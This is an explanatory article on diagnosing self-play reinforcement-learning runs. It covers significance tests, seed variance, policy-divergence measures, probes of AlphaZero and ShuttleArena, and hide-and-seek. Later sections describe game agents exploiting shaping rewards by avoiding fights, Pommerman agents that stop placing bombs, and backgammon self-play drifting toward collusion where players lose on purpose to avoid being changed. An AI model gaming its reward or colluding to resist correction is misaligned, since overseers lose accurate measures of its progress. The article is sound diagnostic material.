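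The hypotheses also affect the length of the test. In the forum discussion *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott explains that Stockfish's settings suit small improvements and recommends others for large ones. The discussion concerns a match between two search depths of the chess engine Komodo, with hypotheses of −1.5 and +4.5 Elo points. The test stopped only at 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, about nine standard errors from an even result. When a test stops early, the win rate at that moment tends to overstate the difference, so a separate match gives a better estimate of its size.

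### From one checkpoint to a training method

A long match can show that one checkpoint beats another, but not that the winner's training method is better, because running the same method with a different random seed would produce a different policy. The GuanDan experiments are a good example of this.

In GuanDan, two teams play a series of rounds, and the early rounds affect the chances of winning the match. The baseline method trained on each round's result and the match result. The second method, Progress, also rewarded any rise in the team's predicted chance of winning the match. A separate model made these predictions, and tests on new matches confirmed that they were informative.

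The experimenters trained both methods with five seeds, then played the Progress checkpoint from seed 1 against the matching baseline checkpoint for the final 1,000 pairs of matches. Progress won both matches in 293 pairs and lost both in 150. With a double win scored as +1, a double loss as −1 and a split as 0, its average was 0.143, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.183. This corresponds to winning 57.2% of individual matches, so the Progress checkpoint was almost certainly better than the baseline checkpoint.

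The other seeds gave different results. The table shows how much better Progress did than the baseline when each played the policy that training started from. The first column of results comes from 200 pairs and the second from 500 new pairs.

| Training seed | 200 pairs | 500 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.145 | +0.128 |
| 2 | +0.135 | +0.182 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.102 |
| 4 | +0.155 | −0.044 |
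| 5 | −0.140 | −0.038 |

Seed 4 had the largest advantage in the first test and lost it in the second, which is expected for some of the highest scores in a noisy comparison. The other four seeds kept the same sign, so most of the disagreement among seeds came from training itself. The average over the first column was +0.034, with a reported interval from −0.080 to 0.147. That interval was computed by resampling only five values, which tends to understate the uncertainty. A standard *t* interval for the same values runs from about −0.16 to 0.22.

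The researchers then trained five more pairs of runs under a plan fixed in advance. Progress did worse than the baseline in all five, by 0.056 on average (interval −0.083 to −0.030). Over all ten seeds, *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* reports an average difference of −0.030 (interval −0.084 to 0.025). This is hard to reconcile with the two groups' separate results, which have a simple average of −0.011, but neither value supports a reliable benefit.

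More evaluation games would not have solved the problem. If *R* independent runs each play *n* pairs, the variance of the average effect is (σ²_run + σ²_pair/*n*)/*R*, where σ²_run is the variance between runs and σ²_pair is the variance between pairs. Training more runs reduces both terms, while playing more games reduces only the second. For the first five seeds, the standard error of the average was about 0.068, and unlimited games would have reduced it only to roughly 0.06.

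The same limit applies to attempts to repair a stalled run. If a team changes the reward and the next checkpoint clearly beats the old one, the team has good reason to keep the new checkpoint. But to find out whether the change caused the improvement, the team has to train several runs with each reward.

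## How can one see what changed in the way the agents play?

A reliable win rate doesn't show which skill made one checkpoint stronger than another, and evenly matched checkpoints can play very differently. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero from four random seeds and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening. Two networks gave about 90% of their probability to one defence, and the other two gave almost as much to another. Chess theory rates the two defences about equal, so this difference might never affect a win rate.

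One way to compare behaviour is to count what happens in each checkpoint's games, such as how often it attacks or how long the games last. Another is to put every checkpoint into the same saved situations and compare their choices. The counts describe real games, but they depend on the opponent and on earlier play. A badminton agent may smash more often only because its opponents now hit more high shots. Using the same situations removes that influence, although some of them may never come up when these checkpoints play.

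### Measuring the difference between two policies

The usual measure for fixed situations is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In state *s*, let π_A(*s*) and π_B(*s*) be the action probabilities of checkpoints A and B, and let *M* be the average of the two. The divergence in that state is

JS(π_A, π_B) = ½ KL(π_A ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(π_B ‖ *M*),

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum over actions of *P* log₂(*P*/*M*). The overall difference between the checkpoints is the mean over a fixed set of states *S*:

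D(A, B) = (1/|*S*|) Σ JS(π_A(*s*), π_B(*s*)).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two checkpoints' action probabilities differ in the same states. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if the policies always give the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. For example, if a fighting agent can either attack or hold back, the divergence is 1 when one checkpoint always attacks and the other always holds back.

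| Saved situation | A attacks | B attacks | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent off balance | 90% | 10% | 0.531 |
| Opponent approaching | 80% | 60% | 0.035 |
| Fighters far apart | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The mean divergence is 0.19, and nearly all of it comes from the first situation, where B has stopped attacking an opponent who is off balance. Moderate changes in all three situations could give the same mean, so a report should also list the states with the largest divergence.

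*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used this measure because it is symmetric and more stable than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can become very large when one policy gives an action almost no probability. *JSON-Bag* (Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) averaged the square root of the divergence instead, which would give 0.31 in the example above. Natural logarithms also change the scale, giving the divergence a maximum of 0.69. Values are comparable only if they are calculated with the same formula on the same states.

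The choice of states matters as much as the formula. Nguyen and colleagues used states from random play to save computing time, but they note that states from the agents' own games might better reflect the real differences. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) averages over states that one of the two policies reaches, so swapping the policies can change the result. For a training run, a reasonable set would mix states from games played by early, middle and late checkpoints, and would stay fixed once chosen.

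Software can also compare game records automatically. Nguyen and colleagues broke the saved states of six tabletop games into small items, such as how much wood a player owns, and compared how often each item occurred. The distances between agents' records correlated with the distances between their policies, with coefficients from 0.62 to 0.97 across the games. But each correlation came from only five agents, including a random player, so it doesn't show that the method can detect small changes between neighbouring checkpoints. A simpler measure sometimes worked better. In Dots and Boxes, the agent could be identified from the number of turns alone in 61% of games, compared with 51% from the item counts.

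### Reading divergence alongside results

A divergence needs a baseline, because two samples of games from one policy will differ a little by chance. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) compared separate sets of games by the same human players. The divergence was at most 0.069 within a player and at least 0.101 between players. A team can likewise measure the divergence between two batches of games from one checkpoint and treat it as the noise level.

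Training itself also changes policies without improving them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Most of this change may be unnecessary for learning. The 10% figure may not apply to self-play, which the paper did not test, but a changed action is not by itself evidence of progress. Comparing probabilities rather than preferred actions filters out the smallest changes. For example, reversing a 51–49 split between two actions changes the preferred action but gives a divergence of only 0.0003.

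| | Results improve | Results stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Large divergence** | The agent has probably learned something new that helps. | The policy may be drifting, cycling or switching between equally good options. |
| **Small divergence** | A few decisive choices may have changed, or the value network may have improved the search. | The run is probably on a plateau, or at a true optimum. |

Comparing every pair of checkpoints helps distinguish drift from cycling. If an agent plays pure rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again, the divergence is 1 between consecutive checkpoints and 0 between checkpoints three steps apart. A drifting policy is unlikely to return to its old choices at regular intervals. A small divergence is good evidence of a plateau only if the saved states include situations where better play is possible.

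### Fixed shots and a forced recovery in badminton

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) combines a checkpoint tournament with fixed situations to study self-play in simulated badminton. Each episode is a single rally, and the reward depends only on who wins it. A receiving player chooses where to meet the shuttle. After contact, the player chooses the shot's direction, height and speed, and then one of 25 court positions to recover to. The network makes these choices separately, so Ding could examine or replace the recovery choice without changing the rest of the policy.

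All runs spent the first 3.0 million steps training mainly against recent checkpoints. Ding then compared continuing this way with switching to a broader pool, in which 70% of opponents came from the run's longer history, 20% were recent checkpoints and 10% were scripted players. Over five seeds, ratings levelled off near 3.0 million steps with recent opponents and at 5 to 6 million with the broader pool, though individual seeds varied. The broader pool also raised the share of scripted players from 5% to 10%, so the older checkpoints may not account for the whole gain.

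For one lineage, Ding also played 30 checkpoints, saved every 0.2 million steps, against one another. Each pairing played 200 rallies, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but some groups of neighboring pairings didn't follow this pattern, which could mean that certain styles did well against certain others regardless of age.

To find out what had changed, Ding fixed the position of the shuttle and both players, sampled shots from different checkpoints, and found that the chosen shots changed over training. The trained policy also responded to its opponent. It was likely to play fast, deep shots when the opponent was out of position or moving away from the target side, and it gave more probability to softer, shorter shots when the opponent was already waiting at the back of the court.

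A second set of probes held the shot and a sampled reply constant and compared recovery positions. After a short shot, the learned policy often moved towards the net to cover a short reply instead of returning to the centre.

Ding then averaged the probes over many situations. The table compares the policy at step 0 with the policy at 6.0 million steps, or at the latest probed checkpoint for shots. The effective number of choices is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy.

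| Choice | Fixed situations | Divergence from step 0, in nats (maximum 0.69) | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot type and landing zone | 27 | 0.17 | About 1.3 |
| Recovery position | 81 | 0.48 | 2.15, up from 1.69 |

Recovery changed more than shot selection on this measure, and it became slightly more varied. However, both divergences measure distance from the starting policy, and a policy that cycles between styles could stay equally far from it. A level curve therefore would not show that learning had stopped. Detecting a stall would also require comparing late checkpoints with each other.

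A changed habit may still have no effect on winning. Ding tested whether learned recovery affected results by keeping each checkpoint's shot policy but making the player recover to a position near the centre of the court. At 6.0 million steps, the average rating over five seeds was about 1683 with learned recovery and 1429 with central recovery. By Elo's formula, that gap gives learned recovery an expected win rate of about 81%. In 1,000 direct rallies between the two versions of one late checkpoint, learned recovery won 79.4%.

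The test is strong evidence that the late policy depends on where it recovers. It doesn't isolate the effect of a single recovery, because forcing the agent back to the centre changes the rest of the rally, including the opponent's next opportunities. The learned shots may also rely on the learned recovery positions, so replacing one could make the other work badly. To find out whether recovery explains the improvement between two checkpoints, a team could give the later checkpoint the earlier one's recovery policy and see how much of the improvement disappears.

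The checkpoint from 6.0 million steps won 86.5% of 1,000 rallies against the one from 3.0 million, but only 54.0% when Ding reduced the simulator's air resistance by 20% without retraining either checkpoint. Learned recovery still beat central recovery in about three quarters of rallies with the reduced air resistance, so its advantage depended less on the exact physics than the advantage of longer training did.

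The simulator also leaves out fatigue, deception and errors in aim. Compared with professional players, the agents played shorter rallies, recovered closer to the net and aimed more often near the sidelines. Exact aim makes those sideline shots safer than they would be for a person. The probe results apply to this simplified game. Ding also selected the situations that were averaged, so the averages don't reflect how often each situation occurs.

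### New strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier and much more visible example of behaviour changing during self-play. OpenAI researchers trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received this reward. Six strategies appeared, although the agents received no reward for using objects.

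| Approximate training episodes | New strategy | Useful count |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away. | Distance moved by agents |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes. | Boxes moved and locked before the search |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to enter the shelters. | Ramp movement during the search |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them. | Ramps locked before the search |
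| 380 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelters. | Box movement during the search |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building. | All boxes locked before the search |

Baker and colleagues warn against tracking progress by reward alone, because of the Red Queen effect. They consider ratings more reliable, but ratings don't distinguish a new strategy from a better version of an old one. In their own runs, the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they could lock them all. Anyone watching only the reward could have missed that the hiders had learned a defence.

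Counting objects is not a complete solution either. Riding boxes increased box movement only slightly, and total movement doesn't show where the boxes went, so recordings were needed to recognise the strategy. Recordings can also expose a strategy that succeeds for the wrong reason. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that hiders in an early version won every game by running away across an arena with no boundaries.

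Baker and colleagues designed five transfer tasks to look for skills that matches might not reveal. Such tasks test whether training on one task helps with another. The agents had to count boxes that disappeared behind a wall, lock a box and return to their starting point, lock boxes in an unknown order, place boxes on marked sites, or build a shelter around an object. The researchers reset the last layer of each network before further training. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did better than both comparison groups on three of the five tasks, but the differences were small.

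The results for policies from the six stages were more useful for diagnosing a run. Performance on the lock-and-return task rose with every stage and was 20% higher at the last stage than at the first. Performance on object counting was very high at the first stage and then declined. Construction skill depended little on the stage, even though shelter building was one of the main changes in play. Agents can therefore gain one ability and lose another while their strategies become more complex. These tests measure how easily a network can reuse what it has learned, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent lost the skill within hide-and-seek.

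*AgentGarten* (2026) revisited hide-and-seek with agents that saw first-person images and learned by a different method. These agents also learned to build shelters and use ramps, which suggests that the game leads to these strategies under more than one training method. The two methods differ too much to compare learning speeds directly.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess, and when

People could see the new strategies in hide-and-seek, but changes in a chess program's judgement are harder to observe, so McGrath and colleagues examined both AlphaZero's moves and its internal activity over one million training steps. They used a fixed collection of positions from human games. For each checkpoint and each layer of the network, they trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict a chess concept from the layer's activity. One concept was whether a player could capture the opponent's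 queen. They measured the probe's accuracy on positions that were not used to train it.

Because the positions were fixed, changes in accuracy had to come from the network, not from changes in the games it played. The probes and AlphaZero's position evaluations showed the rough order in which the network learned. It learned the importance of material, the combined value of the pieces, mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Concepts developed very similarly in a second training run, although runs with different seeds could favor different openings.

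During the rapid opening phase, AlphaZero briefly favoured advancing the queen's pawn as White's second move, then switched to a knight move. Dropping a move once does not establish a cycle, since the policy may have found a better one.

One flat probe curve is weak evidence of a stall. Probes of AlphaZero's activity predicted the chess engine Stockfish's overall evaluation with increasing accuracy until about 128,000 steps. The accuracy then levelled off, but AlphaZero continued to refine its openings for hundreds of thousands of steps. A probe can also detect something that merely tends to accompany the intended concept. McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe's accuracy shows correlation and doesn't establish that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

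Former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik examined 100 random games from each of three matches between checkpoints before seeing the numerical results.

| Checkpoints compared | Main difference Kramnik saw |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | The later one judged material much better during exchanges. |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | The later one better understood attacks on the king. |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | The later one could better tell which attacks would succeed. |

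Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which involve short forcing sequences, before longer-term positional play. To test this, the researchers had each pair of checkpoints play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten positional ones. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, AlphaZero's rating rose 365 points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it rose 152 and 123 points, respectively.

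If the games are treated as independent, chance could easily explain the first difference between tactical and positional gains, but less easily the second. Both comparisons used only ten openings of each type, so a few unusual openings could have affected the results. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial. The procedure is still useful for a stalled run. An expert watches games without knowing the scores and proposes what has changed, and the team then tests that proposal on new games.

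Later work has reduced the need to choose concepts in advance. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then searched the network's internal activity for unfamiliar concepts. The researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another AI agent, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn the concepts from examples. Teaching is a stricter test than prediction because the concept has to help another player choose moves.

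*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to look for signs of planning in an agent, though the study did not involve self-play. The researchers tested a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. Signs of planning appeared early and improved slightly through the rest of training. The researchers retrained the probe for each checkpoint because it predicted the agent's own future behaviour, and the correct answer for a given situation could change as the policy changed. An old probe might have failed even if the agent could still plan.

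## How are passive and reward-exploiting policies detected?

A reward-exploiting policy collects training reward in ways that don't help it win. A passive policy is one kind, which avoids contact or decisive action because doing so earns more training reward. Counting attacks can show that two agents have stopped fighting, but the team still has to find out whether the reward caused this and whether the agents could win more by fighting. The first thing to examine is the shaping reward, which designers add for intermediate events.

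### A survival bonus that discourages fighting

Suppose two agents play a game that rewards them with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The designer adds 0.005 for every step an agent survives, hoping that agents will learn early in training to stay out of danger. The game ends at step 100 if the agents fight, but if they avoid each other, it runs to the 1,000-step limit and counts as a draw.

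| What the agent does | Average outcome | Survival bonus | Total | Total after subtracting the opponent's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights an equal opponent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Avoids the opponent, which also avoids it | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Attacks at the start and is certain to win | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Because of the bonus, two equally matched agents earn 10 points between them by avoiding each other and 1 point by fighting, so both do better by cooperating. Mutual avoidance is also stable, because an agent that attacks at the start gives up 3.5 points even if it is certain to win.

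A smaller bonus would not necessarily help. With a bonus of *b* per step and a probability *p* of winning the fight, attacking at the start is worth 2*p* − 1 + 100*b* and avoidance is worth 1,000*b*, so attacking is better only if 2*p* − 1 is greater than 900*b*. An agent that always wins would attack if *b* were below about 0.0011, and one that wins 60% of its fights would attack if *b* were below about 0.0002. In self-play the opponent is often a copy, so *p* is one half and any positive bonus makes avoidance the better choice.

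Attacking late reduces the agent's reward less. An agent that is certain to win could wait until after step 700, finish the fight after step 800 and earn more than 5. But it would have to discover this by trying late attacks, which it is unlikely to win if it has stopped practising.

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, also weakens the incentive to fight. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, avoiding the fight is worth 0.993 and a certain win is worth 1.003, so an agent with a 99% chance of winning would still do slightly better by avoiding the fight.

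The change looks like success in the training log. Average reward rises from 0.5 to 5 as the fights disappear, and the self-play win rate stays at 50% if the log counts a draw as half a win.

### Subtracting the opponent's reward

The last column of the table shows a simple fix, which is to subtract the opponent's survival bonus from the agent's own. The bonuses cancel because both agents survive for the same number of steps. Attacking then increases the agent's expected reward whenever it is more likely to win than to lose. The subtraction removes the reward for passivity but adds none for attacking, so two equally matched agents still gain nothing on average by fighting.

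OpenAI Five used this method. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the training program subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. Every hero on a team received 2.25 points when the team destroyed one of the enemy's outermost towers. If each team destroyed one, the rewards cancelled, so the teams could not both gain by trading towers.

A zero-sum shaping reward can still favour the wrong goal. A win was worth 5 points to each hero, while destroying a barracks, one of the buildings that guard a team's base, was worth 6. A policy could in principle earn more by destroying barracks than by finishing the game. The subtraction also makes the two teams' shaping rewards add up to zero in every game, so their total no longer shows how much reward the teams collected. Developers who use this method should also log the rewards before subtraction.

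Some designers instead penalize agents for each time step. *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents* (Cohen, 2020) describes Unity's football game, where an agent gets +1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one, and −0.0003 for every step to encourage scoring. In the fighting example, the same step penalty would total 0.03 in a 100-step fight and 0.3 in a 1,000-step draw. A penalty above about 0.0011 per step would backfire, because an agent would then get a higher total reward by losing at step 100 than by drawing at step 1,000. Both agents receive the same penalty, so subtracting the opponent's shaping reward would cancel it.

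Others change the reward for a draw. The robot sumo game in *HARL-A* (2025) gives no reward for a draw and penalises a robot that leaves the ring by itself. An earlier sumo game, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), gave the winner +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and gave both players −1,000 for a draw. Even so, when four-legged agents from different training schemes met, 18% to 29% of games were drawn, calculated from the two sides' win rates. Treating a draw as a loss also means that an agent in a bad position gains nothing by defending until time runs out.

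Unity's *Training with Self-Play* recommends starting with rewards of only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and allowing more training time to make up for the lack of intermediate rewards. It also warns that Unity's Elo calculation takes the result from the last reward of the game, which must be +1, 0 or −1. A survival bonus added to that reward breaks this rule and may corrupt the ratings.

### Potential-based shaping

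Designers can also add intermediate rewards in a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start by giving each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For a fighting agent, the potential might be higher when it is closer to its opponent. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

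where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with higher potential and pays it back if it returns. This prevents a well-known fault. Randløv and Alstrøm found in 1998 that an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward for progress on every lap. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, a full lap earns exactly zero.

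The reason that the best policies don't change is that the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are added up. For an episode that passes through states *s*₀ to *s*_T, the discounted total is

Σ γ^*t* F(*s*_*t*, *s*_*t*+1) = γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy receives the same total from shaping and their ranking doesn't change. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the equivalent result for single actions. Shaping lowers the best achievable return after every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action doesn't change.

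The condition on the final state is easy to miss. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last state to subtract its potential. Any potential left over can favour one ending over another.

The survival bonus is an example of this mistake. If γ is 1 and the potential is 0.005 times the number of steps survived, each step earns 0.005, as in the fighting game. Setting the final potential to zero would subtract 4.995 points on the last step of a 1,000-step draw, which is everything the agent had collected. The draw would again be worth 0 and the win 1. The program has to set the potential to zero when time runs out as well as when a fighter loses, or avoidance will still be rewarded.

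Sam Devlin, Daniel Kudenko and others extended the theory of potential-based shaping to potentials that change during training and to games with several agents. *SAT-MARL* (2020) summarises their work as showing that this shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but can make learning better or worse. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved that the equilibria also stay unchanged in games that need not be zero-sum. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this holds however many of the agents receive the shaping reward.

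This guarantee also applies to bad equilibria. If neither agent can gain by attacking under the outcome reward alone, mutual avoidance is an equilibrium with or without shaping. Shaping may make attacks easier to discover, but it doesn't force the agents out of the stalemate.

The shaping reward and the learning algorithm must also use the same γ. *SAT-MARL* used 1 for shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning. The mismatch adds 0.05Φ(*s*′) to the reward at every step, which slightly rewards staying in states with high potential. The paper found little practical effect, but a stalling agent could collect this extra reward for a whole game.

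*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Survival bonuses, time penalties and zero-sum subtraction therefore lack this guarantee in general, although each may work in a particular game.

### Phasing out the shaping reward

Reducing the shaping reward to zero during training avoids the need to write it as a potential. Bansal and colleagues used this method to train simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants". Beginners could hardly ever win by chance, because they first had to learn to stand and walk. The researchers therefore gave them an exploration reward *s*_*t* at every step and combined it with the outcome reward *R*:

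*r*_*t* = α_*t* *s*_*t* + (1 − α_*t*) × *R* (on the last step only).

The factor α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in a penalty-kick game. Agents typically received the exploration reward for only 10% to 15% of their training.

For comparison, other agents received the full exploration reward as well as the outcome reward throughout training. In sumo, these agents only learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In the penalty-kick game, the defender learned to stand up but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. The agents whose exploration reward had faded out clearly beat them in matches of 800 games.

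The size of the rewards helps explain the sumo result. A humanoid earned 5 points for each step it stayed upright, minus its distance from the centre and small penalties for effort and impacts. Before these deductions, standing for 200 steps earned as much as a win. The agents used a discount factor of 0.995, so an endless series of 5-point rewards is worth 5/0.005 = 1,000, the same as an immediate win. A penalty for a draw 500 steps away shrinks to about 8% of its size.

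A fixed schedule can remove the shaping before the agents have learned enough to do without it. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) tied the reduction to results instead. In a team game against two opponents, they weighted the exploration reward by α = 1 − tanh(1.2*x*), where *x* was the average number of opponents eliminated per game. α is 1 when the agent eliminates nobody, 0.17 at an average of one elimination and 0.02 at two. When harder opponents lowered this average, the exploration reward increased again. An agent trained on a fixed linear schedule got stuck against the second of three scripted opponents, though the researchers say a better-tuned schedule could have done better. Self-play followed, using only the outcome reward.

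### Pommerman agents that stopped placing bombs

In Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman, agents can become passive without a survival bonus. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board, and in the team version diagonally opposite agents are partners. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it and destroys nearby wooden walls and agents. If both teams have survivors after 800 steps, the game is a draw.

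*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the game, warns that an agent can learn never to use bombs because it keeps blowing itself up, which leaves it no way to eliminate an opponent. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) describes this as a local optimum that agents commonly learn.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that an untrained agent that moves at random after placing a bomb kills itself about 40% of the time on a typical starting board. In the middle of an empty board, the risk is still 16%. An agent may need eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents, and at 40% per bomb, its chance of surviving them all is less than 2%.

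Gao and colleagues then blocked moves that would certainly lead to death. Agents trained with this safeguard learned to beat a pair of motionless opponents, which agents without it never did in five days of training. When agents avoid attacking, the cause may therefore be that attacks are too dangerous to practise, and changing the reward may not solve that problem.

Small rewards meant to discourage passivity can create new exploits. To keep agents from camping in one place, Gao and colleagues gave them 0.001 points for entering a cell that was not among the last 30 visited. In principle, an agent could earn nearly 0.8 points in 800 steps by walking long laps, compared with 1 point for a win. *Skynet*, a 2019 paper on a Pommerman agent (unrelated to the 2026 *SkyNet*), instead tracked the last 121 cells visited. The whole board has 121 cells, so laps earn little or nothing.

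*Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Meisheri, Shelke et al., 2019) describes a passive agent named PPOAgent_Cautious. The agent first imitated a scripted player that used bombs, then trained with PPO for 100,000 games without reward shaping. It stopped placing bombs, even to break walls, so it never left its own quarter of the board. Most of its wins came from its teammate's attacks or from opponents that blew themselves up. The agent was not trained through self-play, but its match results show how passivity can distort a tournament.

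| Opponent of the passive agent | Passive agent wins | Draws | Passive agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original imitation policy | 14.9% | 84.0% | 1.1% |
| The same policy with suicidal moves blocked | 1.9% | 95.7% | 2.4% |

A rating system that ignored draws would show the passive agent winning 93% of its games against the policy it started from. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared when the opponent could no longer kill itself.

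A passive agent can have a low draw rate. According to *Skynet*, it is easy to train an agent that never places a bomb yet beats Pommerman's standard scripted player. The agent traps the scripted player on its own bomb by blocking it diagonally. Recording which agent caused each elimination would reveal this behavior, which can't be seen from the win rate.

### Collusion and mediocre stable states

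A training program's selection rule can also reward harmless play. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a backgammon network by letting slightly altered copies challenge it. The champion and challenger played pairs of games with the same dice and the sides reversed. If the challenger won three games out of four, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later in the run, a challenger needed five wins out of six, and then seven out of eight.

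Pollack and Blair describe this as a second game, the "meta-game of learning", in which the champion does well if it avoids being changed. It can limit play to situations where the challenger is unlikely to find a weakness. In chess or tic-tac-toe, the champion could play for draws or always play the same style of game. Where draws are impossible, the two players could take turns losing on purpose, so that the challenger never wins by enough to change the champion. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes mediocre stable states, which are equilibria of the training process even though both players may be weak at the game itself. Selection keeps whatever behaviour prevents change, so these states can arise without the networks planning them.

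Backgammon makes such collusion difficult. It has no draws, and the dice keep producing new positions. As long as the two sides' pieces can still block or hit each other, each player's chance of winning usually stays between 15% and 85%, so a few bad early moves don't settle the game. After 100,000 generations, the network won about 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program.

This success is consistent with the theory but supports it only weakly, because Pollack and Blair did not run the same method on a game that made collusion easy. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) objected that their networks were substantially weaker than his own from 1992. His objection is about the strength of the learning method, so it does not settle the argument about collusion.

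In a self-play run, signs of collusion would include a rising draw rate, a shrinking range of opening moves, and wins that alternate between the two seats. Playing a frozen checkpoint from unfamiliar positions can show whether it has avoided parts of the game it plays badly.

### Checking a suspect run

The following checks go from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | Result that suggests a problem | Another possible explanation |
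|---|---|---|
| Log the outcome reward and each shaping reward separately. | Shaping reward rises, but results against fixed opponents don't improve. | The agent is learning a basic skill that doesn't win games yet. |
| Track draws, timeouts, episode length, contacts and idle actions by generation. | Timeouts and idle actions increase while contacts decrease. | Both sides defend better, or the agents are stuck in a loop. |
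| Replay a checkpoint tournament and score it by outcome alone. | The checkpoint with the highest training reward has worse results than its ancestors. | The matches were too short to rank the checkpoints. |
| Match late checkpoints with early aggressive ones and a scripted attacker. | The late checkpoints lose to attacks that earlier ones could handle. | The agent forgot how to defend for some other reason. |
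| Remove the shaping reward and continue training from a copy. | The copy starts attacking and beats the original. | Extra training helped, whatever the reward. |

The first check would reveal the survival bonus immediately, because the outcome reward would average zero throughout and the whole rise from 0.5 to 5 would appear in the shaping reward. In a game with several shaping rewards, a separate curve for each also shows which one the agent is collecting.

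The counts in the second check need more careful interpretation. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018), games became much longer during one stage of training as the agents got better at escaping bombs. In the next stage, the agents gained the ability to kick bombs and attacked more. An engineer who stopped the run when games became longer would have mistaken better defence for a stall.

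Draws can also come from incompetence. Meisheri and colleagues trained a second, more active agent, which drew 68% of its games against an opponent that never moved. It sometimes got stuck repeating movements within a small area. When the researchers added a rule that interrupted these loops, the draw rate fell to 13%. Counting repeated positions separately from idle actions would help distinguish this fault from avoidance.

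Replaying the tournament under the outcome reward changes how the team ranks the frozen checkpoints, but not how they play. If late checkpoints earn far more training reward than early ones but win no more games, the training reward no longer matches the goal of winning. If they earn more reward and also beat the early checkpoints, the agent may be collecting needless bonuses while still improving.

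In matches against early aggressive checkpoints, the late checkpoint's results have different meanings:

- A loss suggests that the truce with its training partners has cost the agent its defensive skill.
- A win by counterattack suggests that it can still fight when it has to.
- A draw is ambiguous, because the agent may have defended well or simply run away.

A scripted attacker is useful because its aggression doesn't depend on the run's history. If every checkpoint in a run is passive, even the earliest ones may not attack hard enough to provide a test.

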